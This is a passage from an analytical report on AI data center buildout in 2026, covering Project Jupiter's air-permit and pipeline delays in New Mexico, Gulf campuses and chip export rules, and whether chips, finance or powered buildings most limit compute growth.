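Oracle will use the campus, near Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, to provide compute to OpenAI. The campus's planned 2.45 GW of generators would supply 1.3 GW of IT power, which helps explain why published figures for its size differ so much. The Durango Herald reports that local officials backed $165 billion in bonds for the project in 2025. Since then, the main disputes have been about state and federal approvals for its power supply.

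On November 17, 2025, the developer, Acoma, applied for air permits for two gas plants on the campus. It asked for NOx caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year, each just below the 250-ton threshold, though the two plants together would have been far above it. In December, the state's Environment Department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and objected that caps so close to the threshold would be impossible to enforce in practice. Acoma lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department accepted the applications as complete on January 22, 2026.

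The public sent about 7,155 comments. Truthout's *Secretive New Mexico Data Center Plan Races Forward Despite Community Pushback* put the plants' carbon dioxide emissions at up to 14 million tons a year, more than half of what Los Angeles emits. On March 23 the department ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the department cited the comments and the developer's plan to amend the applications.

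The developer withdrew both applications on April 27 and applied to use fuel cells instead. NOx emissions would fall to about 37 tons, 92 percent below the two caps combined. Greenhouse gas emissions would fall much less, to 10.1 million tons a year (D’Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). The change also made some residents more suspicious. Writing for Oracle, Robin (2026) acknowledged in *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan* that people were asking why they should believe a company whose story had changed.

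The fuel cells still needed gas. In September 2025 the pipeline company Transwestern had signed a contract to deliver it by August 15, 2026. On January 29, 2026, Transwestern applied to FERC to build a 17.77-mile pipeline under a blanket certificate, a standing permission for routine projects (Federal Register, 2026). Approval is quick unless someone protests and the company can't resolve the objection.

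On March 20, New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. On April 13, FERC's own staff protested because Transwestern didn't have clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Environmental groups also asked to join the case. Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline for the clearance, and two days later FERC began a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied that no such route was viable. According to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026), the state's land commissioner has refused the company's requests twice. In August, Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening to February 1, 2027.

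Forecasts for the campus varied widely. On June 10, Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted first power in 2029. In September, Holbrook and colleagues at the same firm revised that estimate to first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. They thought FERC was moving unusually fast, but noted that the February date would require it to approve the pipeline within about two months, faster than it had approved any comparable project.

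The state first scheduled the air permit hearing for October 19, then moved it up to September 14, and environmental lawyers complained that this was too rushed (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). On August 23 the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit case and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). The hearing officer then withdrew after environmental groups accused him of bias. On September 17 the court unanimously rejected two environmental groups' challenges and let the permit case continue (KUNM, 2026, *FRI*).

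A week later, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim for relief from a contract because of events outside a company's control. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if delays affected the planned 2028 launch, according to the Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle said it was not leaving the project. A 2028 launch is later than the delivery date Oracle had given investors in June, although that date may have been for only the first buildings.

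Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites an October 8 Bloomberg report that Oracle may start without the pipeline by trucking in compressed gas, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. The volume is probably a bigger problem than the price. The pipeline is supposed to deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units). If a large trailer carries about 500 dekatherms, replacing the pipeline would take about 800 truckloads a day. Trucks could probably supply only a first phase, and the fuel cells would still need an air permit.

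On October 5, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, asked FERC for a more thorough review, including of the campus's own emissions. Later that month, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling.

The state was due to decide on the air permit by November 23. But in early November, the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). It was the first time the developers had wanted more time. Some of the buildings were already standing but had no power. At the start of December, the campus apparently had neither an air permit nor an approved pipeline.

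### What delayed Project Jupiter

Knuhtsen and colleagues write that organized opposition slowed every step of the project. The dates suggest that opponents had a smaller direct effect.

| Delay | Length | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| First air-permit decision, April 22 to July 21, 2026 | 90 days | Public comments; the developer's planned amendments |
| New application for fuel cells | Restarted the review | The developer's original design; the state's objections; uncertain supply of turbines |
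| Pipeline, August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027 | 170 days | State refusal of the route; missing clearance; a tight schedule |
| Court pause, August 23 to September 17, 2026 | 25 days | Environmental groups' lawsuits |
| Later hearing dates | Unresolved in November | The court pause; loss of the hearing officer; a joint request by the state and the developers |

Opponents clearly caused the 25-day pause. They also helped bring about the 90-day extension, which never took effect because the developer withdrew the applications first. The prospect of a long hearing may have encouraged the switch to fuel cells, but the developer had other reasons too. It hadn't secured its turbines, and one application listed two possible models "depending on availability for purchase."

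The developer's attempt to stay below 250 tons may not have saved any time. The state accepted its application in January 2026 and had not issued a permit by November. The Clean Air Act requires a decision on a major source within a year of a complete application. If the state had accepted an application for full review on the same date, a decision would have been due in January 2027, though such decisions can come late.

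The pipeline probably matters more than the air permit, since the campus can't run without gas even if it has every permit. Most of the delay came from regulators and from a schedule that left little room for problems. The missing historic clearance would have been enough to trigger FERC's full review, because the agency's own staff raised it. The company also took a risk unrelated to its neighbors by planning the campus around one unbuilt pipeline.

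The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, is harder to classify. She was acting as a regulator when she refused the route, but she is also an elected official and was running for lieutenant governor. If public anger influenced her decision, opponents deserve much of the credit for the 170 days. Her refusal may not be final. In *PennEast* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company with FERC approval can take state-owned land for a pipeline, so FERC could in effect overrule her.

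The air permit could still become the main obstacle. A developer generally needs the permit before building the generators, and installing 2.45 GW of fuel cells will take time. If FERC approves the pipeline quickly and the hearing slips well into 2027, the gas could arrive before the fuel cells are ready. Each further delay that opponents win would then postpone the compute.

Suppose that without these problems Oracle would have had all 1.3 GW of IT power running by mid-2027. If the campus starts up in mid-2027 and grows steadily to full power in mid-2028, the loss is about 0.65 GW-years. If nothing opens until January 2029, the loss is at least 1.95 GW-years. Opponents caused only part of either loss, and some of the chips meant for New Mexico could go to other buildings in the meantime.

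## Building in the Gulf and other countries

A developer that can't find enough sites or power in the United States could build abroad. Some of the largest foreign campuses planned with American AI companies are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In both countries, the state or the ruling family backs the main developers, and town councils don't vote on rezoning. But very little of the planned capacity was running by December 2026.

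### What Gulf developers have built

The American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

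In early December 2026, G42's data center company said it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The company was also about to deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The first two buildings at the campus took almost 19 months from the announcement, which is not much faster than the largest American sites, where going from empty land to operation takes under two years.

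Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, seems to be running late. In August 2025 its chief executive expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each with up to 100 MW, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025). At the end of August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that its first systems at Humain were serving customers, but did not state their capacity. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to bring up to 250 MW more online, starting in the second half of 2027.

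Humain and the developer DataVolt have also begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). It should open in 2028, according to 东方财富网's Chinese summary of the official announcement, *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026).

Humain's biggest plan is a 6 GW campus about 130 kilometers east of Riyadh. In May 2026, MEED Projects' *Humain* listed the campus's progress as zero and its completion date as November 2029. That date looks implausible, because Humain's own target for the whole country is only slightly more than 6 GW by 2034. In October Humain was still seeking bids for a 100 MW data center in the same area, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

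| Project | Announced | Under construction | Operating in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | First phase of 1 GW, with buildings for 200 MW finished | None confirmed; the first 200 MW is in testing |
| Humain | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 100 MW at Oxagon; no total published for other sites | Some AMD and Nvidia systems; no total published |
| All Saudi data centers, including those not for AI | 3 GW by 2030, 6.9 GW by 2034 | No total published | 467 MW in early 2026 |

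*Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) gives Humain's targets and the 467 MW figure. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives the national targets. It also gives the same 467 MW for early 2023, so the date of that figure is uncertain. Most of the announcements don't specify whether they mean IT power or power for the whole facility.

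Gulf capacity due in the next year or so is small by American standards. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, the Ajman site, the first phase at Oxagon, AMD's 250 MW and an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia add up to about 730 MW, and some of these may overlap. Even if all of it opened by the end of 2027, it would equal about 2 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. If the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE opened by then, the total would equal 4 percent.

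Customers have already claimed much of this capacity. OpenAI is the main American developer at Stargate UAE. Of Humain's 84 MW expansion, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Musk's xAI agreed to be the first customer of a roughly 500 MW Saudi data center, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, planned to open a $5.3 billion group of Saudi data centers in December 2026, ServerNews reports.

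A developer that lost a vote in Ohio in November would therefore need a new building. If the building were announced in January 2027 and took as long as the first two in Abu Dhabi, it would be finished in August 2028. By then, the developer might have found another American site.

### Money, power and cooling

Building in the Gulf isn't obviously cheaper than in the United States. Humain's 100 MW tender is worth an estimated $1 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt, the same as the American campuses whose prices exclude chips. Stargate UAE's price is $30 billion for 1 GW, somewhat below Epoch AI's American estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including chips.

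Access to capital is a better reason to build in the Gulf, but OpenAI can raise money there and spend it on data centers in Texas. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

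Saudi Arabia's money also has limits. Hancock reports that the country's sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to rely on it less. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal estimates that building about half of the announced Saudi capacity by 2030 would take up to $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt. The state oil company Aramco has bought 49 percent of Humain and is contributing $2.6 billion in cash during 2026.

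Humain's grid connections seem to need as much attention as its chips, judging by its latest loans. On November 8 it signed for up to $293 million to buy chips for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The chip loan is $11.7 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for servers and networks, so it probably covers only part of the cost. The lender's program also requires that tenants for at least half of a project's capacity have signed or are close to signing. A Gulf developer without a tenant can therefore have trouble getting a loan, as one in Virginia can.

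The region has a large power supply, but these campuses are also large relative to its grids. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The same five gigawatts would be about 1 percent of average American demand. Al-Kinani reports that Saudi Arabia may need another 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of generation by 2030 for its data centers.

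Heat adds to the power demand. The Saudi lender's target is 1.4 watts of total facility power for every watt of IT power. At that ratio, a campus with 1 GW of IT power would need 200 MW more than one as efficient as those of the biggest cloud companies.

### Chip export licenses

An American company needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to ship advanced AI chips to some destinations, even if power is available there. The bureau's rules for the two Gulf countries now differ.

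The UAE has the easier terms. Since July 10, 2026, its government, G42, G42's subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies have been able to receive advanced chips there without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Others can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. For most of the largest American developers, licensing is therefore no longer the main obstacle to building in the UAE.

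The exemption for G42, the local partner, expires on April 6, 2027, unless G42 becomes an American company or wins a new approval. Hancock reports, citing Bloomberg, that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that Humain and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 1,400 watts per chip, Epoch AI's formula gives about 85 MW of IT power for each company. Humain would need more than 20 approvals of that size to reach its 2030 target with these chips.

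The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the Middle East Institute was still urging the government to publish in January 2026 (*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The terms known from the negotiations covered where Humain would store the chips, who could use them and which network they would join, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. The United States also banned Chinese equipment from the data centers.

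### Missiles and stolen models

War has been the Gulf's greatest drawback in 2026. In March, during Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, drones struck two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions, but its Gulf services were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

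In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Four of Reuters' sources said the 5 GW campus will now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering adding air defenses, using blast-resistant concrete, building halls underground and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase should continue roughly as planned, and G42 told Reuters that work was on schedule. Reuters couldn't determine how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

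Spreading data centers across several sites lowers the chance that one attack destroys them all, but each site needs its own power and protection, and the later phases would be less useful for large training runs. A developer that builds in the Gulf because permits are faster than in the United States risks losing both time and chips in an attack.

A thief could also copy a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. A January 2025 rule would have required export licenses for the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the export category for those weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Protecting weights abroad now depends mainly on the unpublished conditions of chip approvals and on developers' own security.

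Data laws matter less for training, but they can determine where a company runs its models for users. Hancock reports that Saudi rules on government and personal data create demand for local data centers. Those data centers would mostly serve Saudi customers, and some American government customers require their data to stay in the United States.

AI developers disagree about whether to operate in the Gulf. OpenAI is building its models into Emirati public services. In a July 2025 memo to staff published by Wired, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East, arguing that authoritarian governments could use control over AI to gain military power. He also said that Anthropic would seek investment from the region. The memo is more than a year old, and Anthropic needs much more compute now. It isn't one of the eight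 companies with a UAE exemption, but it could perhaps rent capacity there from Amazon or Google, which both have one.

### Whether American refusals sent any of this abroad

None of the Gulf projects described above is documented as having started because an American locality refused a data center. That is unlikely for the biggest projects, because the governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025 and Humain launched the same month, before most of the American local restrictions existed.

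The stated reasons were mostly diplomatic and financial. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The Federal Register describes the UAE's license exemptions as compatible with the American "digital infrastructure buildout," so the Commerce Department evidently expects the Gulf campuses to supplement domestic ones. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that Humain's largest deal with Nvidia, for up to 600,000 chips, includes sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States.

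Humain's unnamed American customer might have lost a site at home, or it might simply have wanted 50 MW quickly.

Opposition could also lead companies to build more abroad without withdrawing any specific American proposal. A company that expects trouble in Ohio or Virginia might approve one more foreign building each year. This effect is probably small so far, because little Gulf capacity is due before 2028. Until then, foreign sites will do little to increase the share of refused capacity that developers build elsewhere.

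Singapore is a clearer case of displacement across a border. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with tight limits. In the meantime, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Because the pause covered all of Singapore, developers could not move elsewhere in the country, whereas a developer refused in one part of the United States can usually try another state. Johor was also close enough to serve the same customers.

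From November 19, 2026, US export rules require a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file the required reports. An American developer that files them can therefore still build in Johor without a license for its chips, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

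### Opposition in other countries

Parts of Europe have cheap land and clean power, but a developer leaving Ohio could face similar local objections there. The best-documented case is in Zeewolde, a Dutch municipality of about 23,000 people, where Meta planned a campus on 166 hectares of farmland. The campus would have used about 1.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or roughly 160 MW on average.

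The municipal council approved the zoning by 11 votes to 8 in December 2021. Opponents objected to the loss of farmland and to giving one company so much renewable power. In February 2022 the national government froze new permits for the largest data centers for nine months. In the March local elections, a party that opposed the campus came first. The Dutch Senate then urged the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the site. Meta paused the project before the end of the month and withdrew in July.

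Meta announced a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in the same month as the Zeewolde pause. It must have been planning the Spanish site before the Dutch project failed, so the site was probably not a replacement. Microsoft may likewise have already planned its extra buildings in Wisconsin.

The temporary freeze also led to a lasting restriction, and the Netherlands now allows new data centers of that size in only two areas in the north. American moratoria could end the same way, because many councils adopted them to gain time to write permanent rules.

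In Ireland, the grid operator has been the main obstacle to new data centers. Data centers use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and the operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s. A later Irish policy requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand, which is similar to American developers' use of on-site power.

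Newer destinations have disputes as well. According to a September 2026 Fortune headline, Google was told to halt work on data centers in Finland. Google had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete.

### The balance of compute with China

Supporters of building in the Gulf often present it as a way to stay ahead of China. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must expand its compute through foreign partnerships to "outscale China." This argument would be much stronger if local opposition in the United States slowed construction enough for China to catch up.

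In early 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 percent. The dataset was incomplete, especially for China, and both countries have built a great deal since.

If the United States still has roughly five times as much compute as China, the moratoria have barely affected the ratio. SemiAnalysis found delays equal to 6 percent of the capacity due in 2027. Even if the United States lost 6 percent of all its compute, the ratio would fall only to 4.7 to one. Opposition would have to remove four fifths of American compute to bring the two countries level. A national freeze lasting several years could have a much larger effect, because China would keep building.

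China is mainly short of advanced chips, so American export policy affects the balance more directly than American zoning does. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the government approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies in November.

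A million H200s would need about 1.2 GW of IT power by Epoch AI's formula. That is about half the capacity that moratoria were delaying in October, although the H200 does less computation per watt than newer chips. When the United States has five times as much compute as China, adding a given amount to China changes the ratio about five times as much as removing the same amount from the United States.

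Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and the November rule tries to limit this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center, in any country, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which together need less than 1 MW. The rule makes an exception for systems that recommend products or posts. If the rule works, capacity that American developers move abroad is unlikely to be used to train Chinese models.

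## Whether sites are the scarcest input

Moving a campus to another state or to Abu Dhabi, or switching it to its own gas plant, delays the developer. The delay reduces total compute only if the industry is short of finished buildings with power. If chips or money are scarcer, the building would have stood partly empty even if it had opened on time.

For any period, measured in gigawatts of IT power,

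compute added ≈ the smallest of (chips delivered, powered buildings ready for them, capacity that buyers can finance)

If powered buildings exceed what the available chips can fill or the available finance can fund, whichever is smaller, the excess is slack. Losing sites then reduces compute only by the amount that the loss exceeds the slack. The table's figure for buildings is from SemiAnalysis' forecast that 38 GW will open in the United States in 2027, and its figures for chips and finance are invented.

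| | With slack in sites | Without slack in sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | 30 GW | 45 GW |
| Powered buildings | 38 GW | 38 GW |
| Capacity that buyers can finance | 40 GW | 42 GW |
| Compute added | 30 GW | 38 GW |
| Compute added after losing 2.3 GW of buildings | 30 GW | 35.7 GW |
| Compute added after losing 10 GW of buildings | 28 GW | 28 GW |

With 8 GW of spare building capacity, losing the 2.3 GW that local moratoria were delaying in October 2026 has no effect on compute, while losing 10 GW reduces compute by 2 GW. Without spare capacity, each gigawatt of buildings lost reduces compute by one gigawatt.

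The model is approximate. Chips that arrive before their building can wait in storage, so some of the compute that a building shortage blocks in one year comes online the next. A company can also get more compute from the power it already has by replacing old chips early, but only if new ones are available.

Totals can also hide shortages at individual companies. Suppose one company has chips for 2 GW and buildings for 1 GW, and another has the reverse. Together they have 3 GW of each, but they can run only 2 GW unless one rents from the other. A frontier developer that loses its next campus could therefore fall behind, at least until it signs a lease, even if other companies have empty buildings.

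Slack is usually small, because companies try not to pay for inputs they can't use. A cloud company that expects its building to open a year late will order its chips later too. So the three quantities tend to stay close together, and a modest change in one can alter which is smallest.

### Chips, memory and packaging

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that the industry was already short of chips by March 2026. All the main AI chip families were moving to the same manufacturing process, N3, at the Taiwanese company TSMC. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, leaving little for phones and laptops. TSMC could not quickly make more because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where it installs its machines. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last two years, until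 about March 2028.

TSMC could use some of the wafers it reserves for phone chips to make AI chips instead. In an extreme case, moving a quarter of the phone wafers planned for 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip draws 2,000 watts, Epoch AI's formula gives 2.4 GW of IT power, slightly more than the moratoria were delaying in October. While chips are the scarcest input, a slump in phone sales that freed this many wafers could therefore add more compute than repealing every local moratorium.

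Those extra chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four in 2026. Ordinary memory had also become so profitable that manufacturers had little reason to switch more production to HBM. Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, was also in short supply, but the shortage was easing because TSMC's customers could use other suppliers.

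By autumn the emphasis had changed. 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* ("SemiAnalysis' founder explains in depth") reports on a semiconductor conference on October 23. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, named substrates, the base layers that connect a chip to its circuit board, as one of the most serious constraints. The Japanese companies that supply substrates have been cautious about expanding. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, expected the first new cleanrooms in 2027 and more in 2028 and 2029.

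Four days before the conference, SemiAnalysis had published a somewhat different view. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) wrote in *Datacenters 2027* that memory and processors might become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, which implies that something else, presumably power or buildings, still was. But seven months earlier, Chiam and colleagues at the same firm had described chips as the main constraint. If analysts with this much data can't settle on an answer, the inputs are probably about equally scarce.

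According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also identifies delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on the growth of data centers.

### Powered buildings

Buildings were the obvious shortage a year earlier. On a podcast in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was chips he couldn't plug in because the company lacked buildings with power.

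The supply of powered buildings is limited by whichever is scarcest among permitted land, electricity, electrical equipment and labor. When a council refuses a site, it reduces the supply of permitted land. If transformers are scarcer than land, the refusal may not reduce the supply of powered buildings, because the transformers can go to another campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that when a buyer drops an order for heavy electrical equipment, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next company in a queue that is three to four years long. They also argue that most cancelled projects never ordered any equipment.

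How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly suppliers can respond. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated lead times for the inputs that an AI company needs as it grows. A small company can rent chips almost immediately, while a company investing $300 billion would need new chip plants. In these estimates, lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. The table combines them with newer estimates from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

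| Input | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Data center | 1 to 2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Data center, counted from the land purchase | Can exceed 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Grid connection in several metropolitan areas | 7 to 10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
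| Most critical electrical equipment | Over 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Bushings for transformer tap changers | 3 to 5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Major upgrade of a chip plant | About 2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| New advanced chip plant | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |

The four years from land purchase to delivery include the wait for power and permits.

The grid connection has the longest lead time in the table, but developers can avoid it by generating their own power. They have no comparable substitute for a chip plant. Patel argued in October that power shortages were easier to work around than shortages of chips and their parts. But on-site power needs turbines or fuel cells, and manufacturers have sold much of their output years ahead.

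Labor shortages delay many projects but probably aren't what limits how much can be built nationally. Developers in Abilene, Texas, have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. On their next campuses, the same companies are using more prefabricated sections, which need fewer skilled workers to assemble.

*The Gap Between the Press Release and the Power Grid*, a June 2026 article on the blog Gradient Flow, argues that in many markets the difficulty is now getting power rather than chips. It also points out that a site with land and permits can sit idle because its electrical equipment isn't ready. Where that happens, buildings are the scarcest input, but another zoning approval would not add compute.

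### The forecast for 2027

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the world to add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027. Over 24 GW of that is at an advanced stage of construction on just 40 campuses. Most of these campuses are more than halfway done, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. Davis and Olson mistakenly reported the 50 GW global forecast as a US figure.

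SemiAnalysis' figures for the United States alone are lower. The firm gave 38 GW in mid-October, and Patel said about 35 GW a week later. Barkin and colleagues counted 33.8 GW in the 20 states with the most capacity due, about three quarters of it already under construction.

New York's pause on state permits has delayed nearly 1 GW, according to Davis and Olson. That is about 2 percent of the global forecast and under 3 percent of the American one. It is also less than the 3 GW difference between SemiAnalysis' two American totals, so nobody could detect the pause's effect by comparing the forecast with the capacity that opens.

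The forecast may well be too high. For it to be right, builders would have to add about as much capacity in one year as the whole world had at the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said on a podcast that he expected only about 25 GW, which he called a hunch. The 40 advanced campuses alone would add nearly that much, so he would be right only if many of them ran late or almost nothing else opened.

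Compute requires chips as well as buildings, so even an accurate forecast of buildings does not by itself predict compute. If the world makes enough chips for 40 GW in 2027 and 50 GW of buildings open, 10 GW of those buildings will have no chips until more are made, and a one-gigawatt delay in New York will not have reduced compute that year.

### Money

Investors now demand much higher returns from some of the companies that build AI data centers. By late October, the American government was paying over 5 percent to borrow for ten years, while unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded close to 15 percent. 李 reports that a bond that financed a cluster for Anthropic also yielded about 15 percent.

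Patel said companies other than the hyperscalers account for nearly half of the capacity the industry wants to build. Few of them can get a loan unless a hyperscaler has promised to rent that capacity. Chip suppliers have begun to help with financing. Nvidia supports some clusters in return for a share of revenue, and Broadcom lets Anthropic pay for chips in something like installments.

The cost of a gigawatt has also risen, from about $40 billion in 2024 to over $60 billion, according to 李's report. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion, and *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses $50 billion. At these prices, filling 50 GW of buildings with chips would cost $1.9 trillion to $3 trillion.

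The hyperscalers can probably pay for their half of the 50 GW, which would cost $0.95 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, expects big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). The other half would cost the same amount, and much of that money would have to come from companies that borrow at 15 percent or depend on a hyperscaler's promise. The comparison is rough because payments for buildings that open in 2027 are spread over several years, but it suggests that finance could limit compute even if every council in the country approved every project.

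SpaceXAI is an extreme example. In August, Elon Musk said the company aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and perhaps more than 10 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos estimate the cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, about what they expect Amazon's cloud business or Google to spend, though SpaceXAI earns much less. By the end of November, the company was cutting the rents it charged for chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 29 percent drop for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, from $15.50 to about $11, while Anthropic was returning chips it had rented.

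A fall in one company's rental prices is weak evidence of a glut, but it is a change from March, when rents had been rising even for chips almost two generations old and Chiam and colleagues couldn't find a small cluster to rent anywhere. If rents keep falling, the limit will be what customers are willing or able to pay for, and neither chips nor buildings will be the scarcest input.

The evidence supports only a tentative ranking, with the most restrictive inputs at the top for late 2026.

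| Input | Late 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, substrates and processors | Probably scarcest overall | Probably scarcest overall | Likely to ease as new plants open |
| Finance | Scarcest for many smaller companies | Could become scarcest overall | Depends on AI revenue and interest rates |
| Powered buildings | Close behind | Mostly under construction | Could become scarcest |
| Turbines and transformers | Scarce, limiting some buildings | Scarce | Some relief from new factories |
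| Packaging | Tight | Tight | Unclear |
| Labor | Delays individual sites | Delays individual sites | Unclear |

This ranking depends heavily on SemiAnalysis, which sells data on most of these inputs. The top three may also be so close that their order changes from quarter to quarter.

### Why the effect could arrive in 2028

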